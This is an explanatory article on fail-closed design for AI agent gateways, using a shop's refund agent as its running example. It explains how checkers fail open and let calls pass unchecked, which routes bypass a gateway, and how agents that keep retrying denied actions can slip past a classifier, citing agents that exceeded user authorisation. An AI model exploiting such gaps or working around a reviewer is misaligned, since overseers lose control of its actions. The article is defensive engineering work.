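# Fail-closed design for AI agents: circuit breakers, safe states and rules for bypassing a safety check

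## What it means for a safety check to fail closed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. For example, an agent can pay an invoice, delete a file or change a customer's record. Because the model sometimes chooses badly, operators often add a safety check that runs before the action. Fail-closed design deals with cases where that check is slow, broken or absent. A check fails closed if the action waits or stops whenever the check returns no result, and fails open if the action goes ahead anyway.

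Before AI agents existed, designers of locks, valves, train brakes and computer access controls had to decide what their devices would do if the power failed or no signal arrived. Agent builders borrow these designers' terms, a few of which have opposite meanings in related fields.

### A refund agent and its gateway

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can answer questions, issue refunds, and change the bank details to which refunds go. The agent's model can move money only by producing a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a paper on building and testing checks for agents, writes this as a pair, c = (tool, args). A refund, for example, is the tool "issue refund" with the arguments "order 1182, $40". In this example, replies to customers also count as tool calls, so the agent can affect the outside world only through tool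 calls.

Every tool call goes to a policy gateway, the component that allows or denies the call before it takes effect. The gateway gets a verdict of allow or deny from a checker, which may be a set of fixed rules, a classifier model, another agent or a person. In *AgentPolicyForge* the checker receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state of the system and the tool's specification. Unlike an audit, a check cannot use information that becomes known only after the call has run, so the checker receives none.

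Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gateway of this kind. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes it with nearly the same example, in which a retailer's agent might refund more than its limit or look up one customer's data during another customer's session. Once an operator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that the policy does not permit. One sample rule permits refunds under $500. Another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order, and it takes precedence when both rules apply. The gateway therefore allows a $40 refund on last week's order. It blocks a $700 refund because no rule permits it, and a $40 refund on an order from five months ago because the second rule forbids it. With only those two rules, it would also block a change of bank details, since neither rule mentions one.

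AWS places the gateway outside the agent, reasoning that an operator cannot trust the model's plan. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, goes further by running the gateway off the agent's host machine and keeping the policy and keys where the agent has no credentials. Both designs control only the calls that pass through the gateway. If the shop's developers also give the agent direct access to the payment system, the gateway cannot block calls made that way.

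### Allow, deny, or no verdict

When the agent proposes a refund, the checker can allow it, deny it, or fail to return a usable answer. The third outcome can happen because the checker has crashed, the network has dropped the request, or a classifier model has produced half a sentence instead of the one word the gateway expected. "Fail open" and "fail closed" are rules for this outcome only. They don't apply when the checker denies a $700 refund and the gateway blocks it, because the check has worked as intended.

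Programmers easily overlook the case where a check crashes before returning an answer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which adds rule-based gates to tool-using agents, defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. If the code crashes, it returns neither. The implementation then fails open, meaning it records the error and runs the original call, so that a bug in a gate does not add new false blocks.

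*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter against leaks of confidential data through coding agents, does the opposite. It blocks if its classifier exceeds a time limit (ten seconds by default), if the network or login fails, or if the reply cannot be parsed or contains an unrecognised decision. The stated reason is that exposed data cannot be recovered, while a needless block only inconveniences a developer. The two papers differ on which is worse, letting a harmful action through or blocking a harmless one. The passages explaining each choice argue for it but do not test it against the alternative. For the shop, *PolicyGuard*'s argument applies well to a change of bank details but rather poorly to an answer about opening hours.

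Access-control engineers named the missing verdict long before anyone built agents. OASIS, a standards body, publishes a language for access rules in which the gateway goes by the name "policy enforcement point" and the checker by "policy decision point". The current edition, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), has four possible decisions. Besides Permit and Deny there is Indeterminate, when the checker is unable to evaluate the request, and NotApplicable, when it has no policy that covers the request. Among the causes of Indeterminate are missing information, network errors while the checker fetches its policies, and division by zero, so even a checker made of fixed rules can come up empty. The standard then defines how three kinds of gateway respond:

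| Checker's decision | Base gateway | Deny-biased gateway | Permit-biased gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | permits | permits | permits |
| Deny | denies | denies | denies |
| Indeterminate | undefined | denies | permits |
| NotApplicable | undefined | denies | permits |

Deny-biased is fail closed and permit-biased is fail open. In the cells marked "undefined", the operator has not chosen between them, so the behaviour depends on whoever wrote the code. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor, keeps the same four decisions.

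In the 2017 text, a Permit may also come with obligations, which are duties the gateway must perform along with the action. The Permit is usable only if the gateway can perform all of them. For example, if a Permit requires the gateway to write the refund to the fraud log and the gateway cannot do so, it must not permit the refund.

A checker that has crashed returns none of the four decisions, not even Indeterminate, so the gateway needs its own timeout to detect the failure. *PolicyGuard* uses a ten-second timeout.

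The boundary also depends on the product. When no rule covers a tool, XACML returns NotApplicable, which is not a verdict, while the AWS gateway issues an ordinary denial, as *aiAuthZ* does by default. Some checkers have additional verdicts. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' failures, tests guardrails that can pass a call, block it, or send the agent corrective feedback so that it can try again. If the retries run out, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Corrective feedback counts as an answer, so a gateway that receives it does not need a fail-open or fail-closed rule.

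A checker can be working properly and still be unable to decide whether a tool call is safe. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which guards tool calls with formally verified rules, fails closed when it cannot determine what a call would do. Its examples include general shell commands, market orders without a price, and tools whose behaviour nobody has reviewed. It counts denials under a rule separately from fail-closed errors. Operators would benefit from doing the same, because a log that contains only the word "blocked" doesn't show whether the agent is misbehaving or the checker is down.

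A single policy denial can also cause many later calls to fail closed. In *LEANGUARD*'s medical test cases, the policy usually denied a patient's registration, and most later calls then failed closed because they referred to a patient who did not exist.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional policy enforcer in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The enforcer uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or does not parse, the enforcer returns "allow". Five of its six return paths allow the call, and only a reply that parses can deny it. Two later guards are designed to fail closed when a checker reports an error, but they never trigger because the enforcer has already turned each error into an ordinary "allow", with no sign that a verdict was missing.

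### Wrong verdicts are a different problem

A checker can also return a wrong verdict promptly. It may allow a fraudster's refund, which is a missed danger, or deny an honest customer's $40 refund, which is a false alarm. The gateway can't distinguish these errors from correct verdicts, so it carries them out. Even a gateway that always fails closed will pay every fraudulent refund its checker allows.

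*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway inside an operating system that all agents' tool calls pass through. One of its layers uses a probability from a language model. If the engine that runs the model is unavailable, the gateway denies every tool call on the system until the engine recovers. The paper states plainly that this guarantee does not cover a model that returns a well-formed but wrong probability. For that case, the design relies on a calibration check at startup and a separate layer of fixed principles.

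Wrong verdicts and checker outages call for different work. Testing reduces wrong verdicts. *AgentPolicyForge*, for instance, builds its violating test cases, such as a transfer that exceeds the policy's limit, entirely from permitted tools, so that a checker cannot score well by recognising forbidden tool names. Such testing doesn't settle what the gateway should do while the checker is offline. To a customer waiting for a legitimate refund, though, a fail-closed hold feels the same as a false alarm.

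### Where the idea comes from

The security version of the idea goes back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who in 1975 listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They credited the principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made ten years earlier. Under this principle, a system should deny access to anyone without explicit permission, instead of admitting everyone except those on a list of exceptions.

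Their argument depends on which mistakes people notice. Suppose the shop's developers add a tool for issuing store credit and forget to write a rule for it. If the gateway allows only what is on a list, the tool won't work, and someone will complain by the afternoon. If the gateway blocks only what is on a list, everyone can use the tool, and the omission may stay hidden until the accounts fail to balance. A large system is certain to have some omissions, so it is important that people notice them.

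Strictly, this principle covers missing permission, not a crashed checker. The same reasoning applies to both, but a system can have one protection without the other. For example, a gateway may deny every unlisted tool and still let calls through whenever its checker times out. Operators who read "default deny" in a product description should ask separately what happens when the checker is down.

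MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, now lists the permissive fallback in its public catalogue of software weaknesses as *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", an entry that cites Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep things running and save on administration and support. According to MITRE, the weakness at a minimum gives administrators a false sense of security.

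### Fail-safe, fail-closed and fault-tolerant

Engineers outside computer security use "fail-safe" more broadly, for any device whose failure does little or no harm to people, property or surroundings. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a split pipe stops the train. This definition doesn't involve permission or access, which can cause confusion when the term is used in computer security.

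The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines *fail safe* as a shutdown that prevents damage to data, property and life, though security may suffer. It defines *fail secure* as a shutdown that preserves the secure state, though damage may follow. Fail-closed belongs with fail-secure, as do Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults", despite their name.

An electric door lock shows how failing safe can differ from failing closed. If a fire cuts the power, a fail-safe lock releases, so people can get out and firefighters can get in, though a thief could too. A lock that fails closed stays shut, which protects the contents of the room but may trap anyone inside, so it is the wrong lock for that door. A fault-tolerant lock keeps working after a part has broken, for example by using a battery to continue reading badges when the power fails. But when the battery runs down, the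 lock must either release or stay shut. Fault tolerance makes that choice rarer but doesn't remove it, and the same is true for an organization that runs two checkers in case one crashes.

For the refund agent, failing closed is usually close to failing safe, since a customer who waits an hour for $40 has lost little. Failing closed can do more harm with the bank-details tool. Suppose a customer asks to change their bank details because a thief has taken over the old account. The checker is down, so the gateway holds the change, and a refund that the checker approved before the outage goes to the thief. Holding the change was secure in the narrow sense that no unchecked action ran, but it still caused harm. A stopped system therefore needs a safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm, which is not always the one where all actions stop.

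### Closed gates and closed circuits

One more word needs care. A closed gate lets nothing through, and a gateway that fails closed blocks. A closed electrical circuit is complete, so current flows, and it is the open circuit that carries nothing. Software engineers took the term "circuit breaker" from electricity and kept the electrical sense. Their circuit breaker is a switch that trips after a set number or rate of failures. While it is closed, calls go through; once it trips it is open, and calls stop. (A 2024 method of training language models to refuse harmful requests also goes by the name "circuit breakers"; it shares nothing with the software switch but the name.)

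Both senses can apply in a single incident. Suppose the shop adds a breaker that stops the gateway from sending requests to the checker after repeated failures. If the checker goes down, the breaker opens and no verdicts come back, so a gateway that fails closed holds every refund. An engineer can then correctly report that the refunds are stuck because the breaker is open and the gateway has failed closed.

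## What the gateway does when no verdict comes back

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a $40 refund on order 1182. The gateway intercepts the tool call, looks up the rules that apply, sends the call to the checker, parses the answer and writes a log entry before it passes the call to the payment system. Any of these steps can fail, and a fail-closed gateway needs a planned response to each failure.

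### One refund, step by step

A crashed gateway cannot block anything, so another component has to hold the refund. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, which covers a small open-source gateway, lists about two dozen faults and the response to each. In that design, a wrapper around the refund function first requests permission from the gateway. If the gateway is unreachable or replies with anything other than HTTP's success code, the wrapper denies the request itself and the refund function never starts.

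In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the component that executes actions refuses any action without a signed permit from the gateway, and each permit covers one exact action. If the gateway is down, it issues no permits, so nothing runs. In Fatmi's test on a single machine, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. The paper also reports coverage of 0.9993, which by its own definition leaves about 7 executions per 10,000 attempts without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately injected during the test.

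AegisAgent denies a call if the rule lookup finds no rule for the tool, and it refuses to start if it can't read the policy file. An outdated policy is harder to notice because the lookup still returns an answer. If the shop lowered its refund limit from $500 to $100 this morning and one gateway still has yesterday's policy file, that gateway will allow a $300 refund without any error. To prevent this, Fatmi's permits carry the policy's version number and a fingerprint of the system's state, and the executor rejects a permit if either doesn't match the current one. None of 50,000 attempts under an outdated version succeeded.

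A gateway's rules can also be up to date but faulty. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into gateway rules. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login, so no conversation could get past that point. A gateway would have enforced such a rule as an ordinary denial, with no error to alert the operator. Automatic checks before deployment repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

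A gateway can detect timeouts and crashes in the call to the checker by setting a time limit, such as the ten seconds in *PolicyGuard*. The limit needs to be set carefully when the checker is a language model, because the model can be much slower than the other checks. The gateway in *Governed MCP* runs six layers in a fixed order: the format of the call, the agent's trust level, a rate limit, a filter for known attack patterns, a language model's judgement, and a set of fixed principles. The other five layers and the audit record take about 11 microseconds in total, while the model takes about 358 milliseconds. The model handles one call at a time, so the gateway can process roughly 2.8 calls per second and the rest wait in a queue. When many calls arrive at once, a gateway with a short time limit could treat queued calls as crashes and start holding good refunds.

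Next, the gateway has to parse the answer. The parser should accept only the exact form it expects and treat everything else as no verdict. For example, "Allow, unless this is a new customer" contains the word "allow" but is not a usable verdict.

The audit log can also fail. If AegisAgent's audit queue is full, the gateway denies any action that is high-risk or would change something, because it couldn't be recorded, but still allows low-risk reads. If the log write fails after the checker has allowed the refund, the gateway returns an error, which the wrapper treats as a denial. The gateway also marks itself unhealthy so that new traffic goes elsewhere. *Governed MCP* has a small gap in its logging. In the paper's text, the audit record is unconditional, but the pseudocode records every denial except the one for an unavailable model, which is the event an operator would most want recorded.

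The remaining danger just before execution is that the permission no longer fits the action. In AegisAgent, a person's approval expires after a set time and can be used only once. AegisAgent also compares a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the action about to run with the hash of the approved action, so approval for a $40 refund can't be used to pay out $400.

The pseudocode below puts the steps together for the shop.

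```
verdict = NONE
try:
    rules   = load_current_rules(call)       # error if missing or outdated
    answer  = ask_checker(call, rules, time_limit)
    verdict = parse(answer)                  # ALLOW or DENY, otherwise error
    write_log(call, verdict)
catch any error:
    if verdict is not DENY:
        verdict = NONE

if verdict is ALLOW:
    return pay(call, refund_key)
if verdict is DENY:
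    return "Forbidden. Do not seek the same result another way."
return "Not checked. Nothing was paid. Try again later."
```

The variable starts as NONE, and only a parsed "allow" with a successful log entry leads to a payment. A failure the programmer didn't anticipate also reaches the last line. The payment call sits outside the error handler because the money may already have moved when an error occurs there.

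### Failing open by accident

Reversing two choices in that code would make it fail open. A programmer might start the variable at ALLOW and change it only when the checker rejects the call, or write an error handler that logs the problem and carries on. Both are reasonable in ordinary software, where a fault in a side task shouldn't bring down the main one. Gemini CLI's policy enforcer fails open in this way. It returns "allow" after most of its own errors, and it checks a call against an empty policy when the tool has no policy. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* attributes 44% of the cases it classes as "conflicting verdicts" to fail-open handling.

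Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is another example. Users can attach hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, exit code 2 blocks the call, but after any other error code Claude Code shows the error and continues. A program that crashes usually exits with code 1, and Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* warns that a safety script that does so blocks nothing. Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127* relays a bug report in which a space in a folder's name kept eleven safety scripts from starting. They missed 6,865 invocations in one session, and the tool calls went ahead. The scripts worked when the user ran them by hand and appeared in the list of active hooks. This is a second-hand account of a single session, but the behaviour follows from the documented rule.

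An upgrade can change what a gateway does when no verdict comes back. API7, which makes software for routing network traffic, documents its AI gateway's failure rules in *Guardrail Behavior*. Until version 0.11.0, a guardrail (API7's word for a check on content) let a request through by default when its backend was unreachable. It now blocks the request by default. Another change can make the gateway more permissive. The "fail open" setting used to have no effect on simple keyword filters, but now it does. If an operator had already switched it on, then after the upgrade those filters start releasing content that the gateway cannot read, even though nobody changed the configuration.

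The same gateway can also skip a check when it redirects a request. An operator can attach a guardrail to one model and later place that model in a group that distributes requests among several models. The gateway then runs only the group's guardrails on requests sent to the group, even those that end up at the guarded model. An operator who sets up such a group for reliability could therefore lose the check. API7's remedy is to attach the guardrail to the group as well.

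### Routes the gateway never sees

A rule for missing verdicts applies only to calls that reach the gateway. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) set out to measure how many do. They listed fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, from an ordinary tool call over the network to work that a tool leaves running in the background. They then compared eight setups, one with no controls and seven with controls in front of the agent, inside the software that runs it, or in the kernel (the core of the operating system).

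The measurement replayed a fixed set of fifteen actions through each setup, without a language model, and compared each control's own log with the record from a separate kernel sensor. An action counted as "checked" if the control evaluated it, "bypassed" if it took effect without being evaluated, and "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stopped it.

The simplest gateway checked only tool calls sent over HTTP. Even with a permission check inside the agent's software and a gateway in front of its tools, only seven of the fifteen actions, the tool calls, were checked. The other eight, including direct network connections, file writes and access to credentials, took effect without any policy evaluation.

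In principle, a control in the kernel can check thirteen of the fifteen paths. The kernel product that Toyoda and colleagues tested checked seven of the fifteen actions and missed the rest, including all seven tool calls. It missed nearly the opposite set of actions from the gateway, and adding their results suggests that the two together would have checked fourteen. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers in this way but did not test that pair. Their fifteen actions covered only four of the fifteen paths, so the results for the other eleven come from analysis of the designs. That analysis found five paths that no combination of controls outside the kernel can check.

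The shop can prevent direct connections to the payment system with a network filter that blocks all connections from the agent's machine except those to the gateway. In the guardscope runs, such a filter stopped both direct network actions.

Toyoda and colleagues also used a test that operators could copy. Because a control can be running without yet enforcing anything, they sent one action that the policy had to deny before each run, and went ahead only after the control had refused it and the refusal had appeared in the log. A shop could send a $700 test refund through each known route every morning and raise an alarm if one succeeds.

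### Failing open on purpose

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* let a call proceed after a crash, and the paper's experiments help to show when that choice is defensible.

One study tested an airline's customer-service agent on a benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids. If the agent asks to cancel a non-refundable booking, the tool cancels it and reports success. In 78% of the failures, the booking records ended up wrong without any tool error. With four added gates to reject forbidden changes, the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o mini, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials. A repeat with 750 fresh trials gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that run.

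The fail-open rule is meant to limit false blocks. An audit of five candidate gates compared each blocked call with the correct solution and found that false blocks were a problem.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly | Wrongly | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
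| Basic-economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The baggage gate wrongly returned "reject" 40 times out of 42. The fail-open rule couldn't prevent these errors because it applies only when a gate returns no verdict. In a comparison on retail tasks, the agent succeeded 57.8% of the time with gates and 62.5% without them, a difference that could be chance. The main cause was a bug that blocked corrected retries, and there too the faulty gate had returned a verdict rather than crashed. The measured harm therefore came from wrong verdicts, and the figures don't show how often a gate crashed or how much the fail-open rule helped.

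The effect of a gate crash would differ between the two sets of tasks. The retail tools check most of the rules themselves, so if a gate crashes there, the tool will usually still refuse a forbidden change. The airline tools have no check behind the gate, so a crash there brings back the silent failure that the gate was meant to prevent. Failing open is therefore easier to defend where a second, independent check comes after the first.

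*Governed MCP* has no such second check for what its language model judges, and it denies every call while the model is unavailable. Its tests support treating the model as essential, since the remaining layers let through 27 of 37 dangerous calls without it.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions that would otherwise need a person's permission. The review can happen on a server. If the server does not offer reviews, Claude Code sends the action to a classifier through its own request, so the action is still checked. If the server should have returned a verdict but didn't, for example because of a timeout, a cut-off response or an unreadable result, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can end the agent's turn.

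The same product applies a looser rule to text. When an agent hands part of its work to a helper agent, the classifier reviews the helper's work and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. A warning wouldn't be enough for a payment, but it is a reasonable substitute for review here because a report changes nothing until someone acts on it, and any later action that needs review still has to pass the classifier.

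### "Not checked" and "forbidden"

A held refund and a denied refund look the same in the payment system, but the agent should handle them differently. If the refund is forbidden, the agent should stop trying and tell the customer so. If the checker was down, the agent should wait, retry the same request and tell the customer that the refund is pending. An agent that receives "forbidden" in both cases will wrongly tell an honest customer that the refund was denied, or offer store credit in place of money the customer is owed.

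Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, distinguishes a denial from a timeout. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that rules on actions outside the main agent's normal permissions. If the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the main agent the reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The main agent must then either find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

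Claude Code's messages differ in a similar way. Anthropic's list of errors includes a message that auto mode "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". API7's gateway gives some refusals of this kind the code "guardrail_unavailable", and its metrics label the cause of each failed check.

Some evidence suggests that the wording matters. In one airline task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent kept running into the same gate rejection and failed all five trials. The paper also acknowledges that part of its overall gain may come from the reasons the gates return, since the agent uses them to plan its next step. It did not compare informative messages with generic ones, and in these documents neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports a measured effect for the separate wording.

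An agent told only that its action was "not checked", and so not proven unsafe, might look for another tool that does the same thing. The gateway should therefore also tell the agent that the action did not run, that the agent must not look for another way to do it, and when it may retry.

### Retrying without paying twice

An agent that is allowed to retry needs protection against paying twice. A retry is harmless if the checker timed out, because the gateway never sent the refund. But if the payment system timed out, it may have paid the $40 before its reply was lost, and a new request could send another $40. The agent sees a timeout in both cases.

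An idempotency key prevents this by giving repeated requests the same effect as a single request. The shop's order system creates a unique key for the refund and includes it in every attempt. The payment system stores the key with the outcome. If the key arrives again, the payment system returns the stored outcome and sends no money. The key must stay the same across retries, so it is safer for ordinary code to create it than for the agent's model to produce one on each attempt.

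Checking whether a key exists and then paying leaves a brief gap in which two simultaneous requests could both find no key. Fatmi's gateway prevents this with a single indivisible step that only one request can complete, while the others wait and receive the same decision. In a test with a million duplicate requests from 64 concurrent workers, no action ran twice. The test covered the gateway's own executor. A shop would still need its payment provider to honour the key, since a connection can fail after the gateway has acted.

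Fatmi derives the key from the action itself by putting the request in a standard form and hashing it, so two requests that differ only in the order of their fields get the same key. But two separate refunds can also get the same key. If a customer returns two identical $40 lamps from order 1182, the second refund would have the same hash as the first unless the request also identifies the item or includes a refund number.

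Rejecting repeated messages is a weaker protection. AegisAgent marks each request with a one-time code and rejects any request whose code has already been used. This stops copied requests, but the agent can't tell from a rejection whether the first attempt made the payment. The gateway should also check each retry afresh instead of reusing an old permission, because in Fatmi's worked example the same action got a different answer once the policy had tightened or the system's state had changed.

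### When the checker wrongly allows

None of these measures catches a wrong "allow". *Governed MCP* tested its full gateway on 101 tool calls that its author wrote and labelled. With its model running normally, the gateway let through 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. To reduce false blocks, the layer that uses the model logs a warning and lets a call continue when the model classifies it as dangerous with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.90.

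Fixed rules have the same limit. On the airline benchmark, Yu and colleagues' compiled rules cut violations from 66.3% of the agent's changes to 2.6%. But in a separate test of resistance to malicious instructions, a forbidden calendar entry still went through because the compiled rule was weaker than the written clause it was based on.

A human checker can also approve too readily. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and Anthropic cites the figure to support its own classifier. But it also warns that manual review can become a habit.

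## How a circuit breaker works and what it should do when it trips

The rules so far cover a single refund whose check returns no verdict. If the checker is down for ten minutes, the gateway has to apply them to hundreds of tool calls, and it may wait out the full time limit on each one. A circuit breaker reduces this waiting by counting failures and, after enough of them, stopping requests to the failing service for a while.

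A breaker can also use the same kind of counter to monitor the agent. It trips on behavior such as overspending or repeatedly attempting actions that are denied, whereas a breaker on the checker trips when the checker keeps failing.

### Closed, open and half-open

AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* credits Michael Nygard with popularising the software circuit breaker in *Release It!* (2007), a book about keeping large systems running. The breaker is a small piece of code between a caller (here, the gateway) and the service it calls (the checker). It is always in one of three states.

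| State | What happens to a request for a verdict | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes to the checker, and the breaker counts failures | Failures reach the threshold, and the breaker opens |
| Open | The breaker answers at once, and the checker receives nothing | The cooling-off time runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | One request, or a few, goes to the checker as a probe | Success closes the breaker; failure opens it again |

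The operator chooses the failure threshold, the cooling-off time and the number of probes. Some breakers count consecutive failures, and others use the failure rate. Salesforce's *Circuit Breaker* describes one that opens when more than half of the last 100 calls have failed. It returns errors for 60 seconds, then lets calls through again and reopens if more than five of the first ten fail. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* suggests keeping the breaker open for a few seconds at first, then increasing this to minutes if the fault persists.

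The operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Fowler points out in *Circuit Breaker* that some errors are normal and should not trip the circuit. For a breaker on the checker, a timeout, a crash or an unreadable reply is a failure, but a denial is a success because the checker has done its job. A breaker on the agent counts denials as failures, but not timeouts.

### What LiteLLM's breaker prevents

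LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and the language models they use. It stores rate limits, cached answers and spending totals in Redis, a fast in-memory store, so nearly every request depends on Redis. *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures* (Jaffer, 2026) explains why a slow Redis is more dangerous than one that is down.

If Redis is down, the gateway detects this immediately and reads from its main database instead, but if Redis is slow, each request hangs for up to 30 seconds. With 100 copies of the gateway running, the waiting requests use up the available threads. When the timeouts expire, all the copies query the main database at once. Jaffer puts the load at 100 times normal, enough to bring down the database and then the gateway.

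LiteLLM's breaker opens after five consecutive failures. For the next 60 seconds, every Redis call fails instantly, and the gateway checks logins and rate limits against the main database, which now receives a steady flow of requests instead of a burst. The gateway then sends a probe to Redis. The breaker closes if the probe succeeds; otherwise, the 60-second wait restarts. Jaffer reports that Redis slowdowns no longer spread in this way, but gives no measurements.

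The code in Jaffer's article lets through more calls than the article describes. It blocks calls only in the open state, so once the first caller has switched the breaker to half-open, all other calls get through until the probe succeeds or fails. If Redis still takes 30 seconds to time out, requests could pile up for 30 seconds. LiteLLM's shipped version may differ, but a programmer who copies the article's code should add a lock that admits only one probe.

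### What to answer while the breaker is open

Nygard's pattern specifies when to stop calling a failing service but not what the caller should receive in the meantime, and published breakers differ on this. Fowler's sample code raises an error. Microsoft also allows a default value that makes sense to the application. *Napkin Problem 11*, an essay on breakers for websites, gives the example of a site that treats everyone as logged out while the breaker for its login session store is open. LiteLLM still performs its usual check, but by a slower route. This is the best option where a second route exists, because the limits stay in force.

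A circuit breaker needs more care around a safety check than around a website's session store. AIRS, a scanning service from the security company Palo Alto Networks, can check the text going into and out of a language model. *Circuit Breaker*, the documentation for a published AIRS integration, describes a breaker with the same settings as LiteLLM's. It opens after five failures in a row, waits 60 seconds, then sends one probe. While the breaker is open, the integration makes no calls to AIRS and returns a "synthetic allow result", so every prompt and response passes unscanned. The breaker is on by default and logs an event each time it opens or closes.

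The same state machine could return "deny" instead. Suppose the shop puts this kind of breaker between its gateway and its checker, and its agents together propose one tool call a second. The checker goes down for ten minutes and immediately refuses every connection.

| Time into the outage | Breaker | If the open breaker returns "allow" | If it returns "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:01 to 0:05 | Closed; five requests fail and it opens | The gateway's own rule decides | The gateway's own rule decides |
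| 0:06 to 1:04 | Open | 59 calls run unchecked | The gateway blocks 59 calls |
| 1:05 | Half-open; the probe fails and it reopens | The gateway's own rule decides | The gateway's own rule decides |
| 1:06 to 10:04 | Open, apart from a failed probe each minute | 531 more calls run unchecked | The gateway blocks 531 more calls |
| 10:05 | The probe succeeds and it closes | Checking resumes | Checking resumes |

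In both columns, the breaker sends 14 requests to the failed checker instead of 604 and answers the other 590 calls itself. If the checker would normally deny one call in a hundred, answering "allow" lets through about six bad calls, and answering "deny" blocks about 584 good ones. The checker recovered at 10:00, but the breaker didn't send a probe until 10:05, so the breaker alone was responsible for the last few seconds of either result.

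If a gateway already fails closed, a breaker that returns "deny" has little effect on safety. The gateway would have blocked those calls anyway, but only after each had waited out the time limit. With one call per second and a ten-second limit, about ten calls would be waiting at any moment. A breaker that returns "allow" does affect safety, because its response looks like a verdict. Even a gateway that blocks on every error will then run the call, which is how errors got past the later guards in Gemini CLI.

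The choice of answer also affects how low the threshold can be set. The AIRS documentation warns that a threshold of two or three may bypass scanning after a brief fault. Even at the default of five, a five-second fault in the shop's checker would open the breaker and leave the next 59 calls unchecked. With "deny", the same fault would delay those calls by about a minute, so an operator could accept a lower threshold.

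Returning "deny" when the checker gave no verdict is also a flaw, because it confuses "not checked" with "forbidden", and any breaker on the agent would count denials that the checker never issued. A better design returns an error that means "no verdict" and lets the gateway apply its rule for each tool. The gateway can then hold a change of bank details and still let the agent give out the opening hours.

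Anthropic has built two breakers of this kind into Claude Code, and both fail closed. One applies when the checker is a person. In auto mode, certain commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's home directory, bring up a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in time, Claude Code denies the command. According to Anthropic, after three unanswered prompts it stops showing them and immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

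The other breaker ends the agent's turn after ten server responses in a row without a verdict. If no person is present, the whole run ends with an error, according to Anthropic's list of errors. Claude Code sometimes also adds a wait before the agent's next attempt. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code kept denying unreviewed actions without limit. This breaker stops the caller, whereas Nygard's stops calls to the failing service and lets the caller continue.

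### Breakers on the agent

An operator should limit how many times an agent can retry a denied action, because an agent that keeps proposing the same bad refund may eventually get it through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises a danger once will probably recognise it again.

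*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex stops after repeated denials to make the agent less likely to game the reviewer. Developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

In the current open-source version of Codex, OpenAI sets the limit at three consecutive denials, or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. Anything other than a denial resets the consecutive count. When the breaker trips, Codex issues a warning and aborts the turn.

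Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and goes back to asking the user for permission. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. A separate safety filter can reject the classifier's own request because of earlier text in the conversation, but these refusals no longer count towards either limit.

According to Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, Claude Code ended a run that reached a limit when nobody was present to ask. The current documentation says that if an unattended run has no tool that answers permission prompts, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. Such a run can therefore continue after twenty denials, though it can still end if the checker stops responding.

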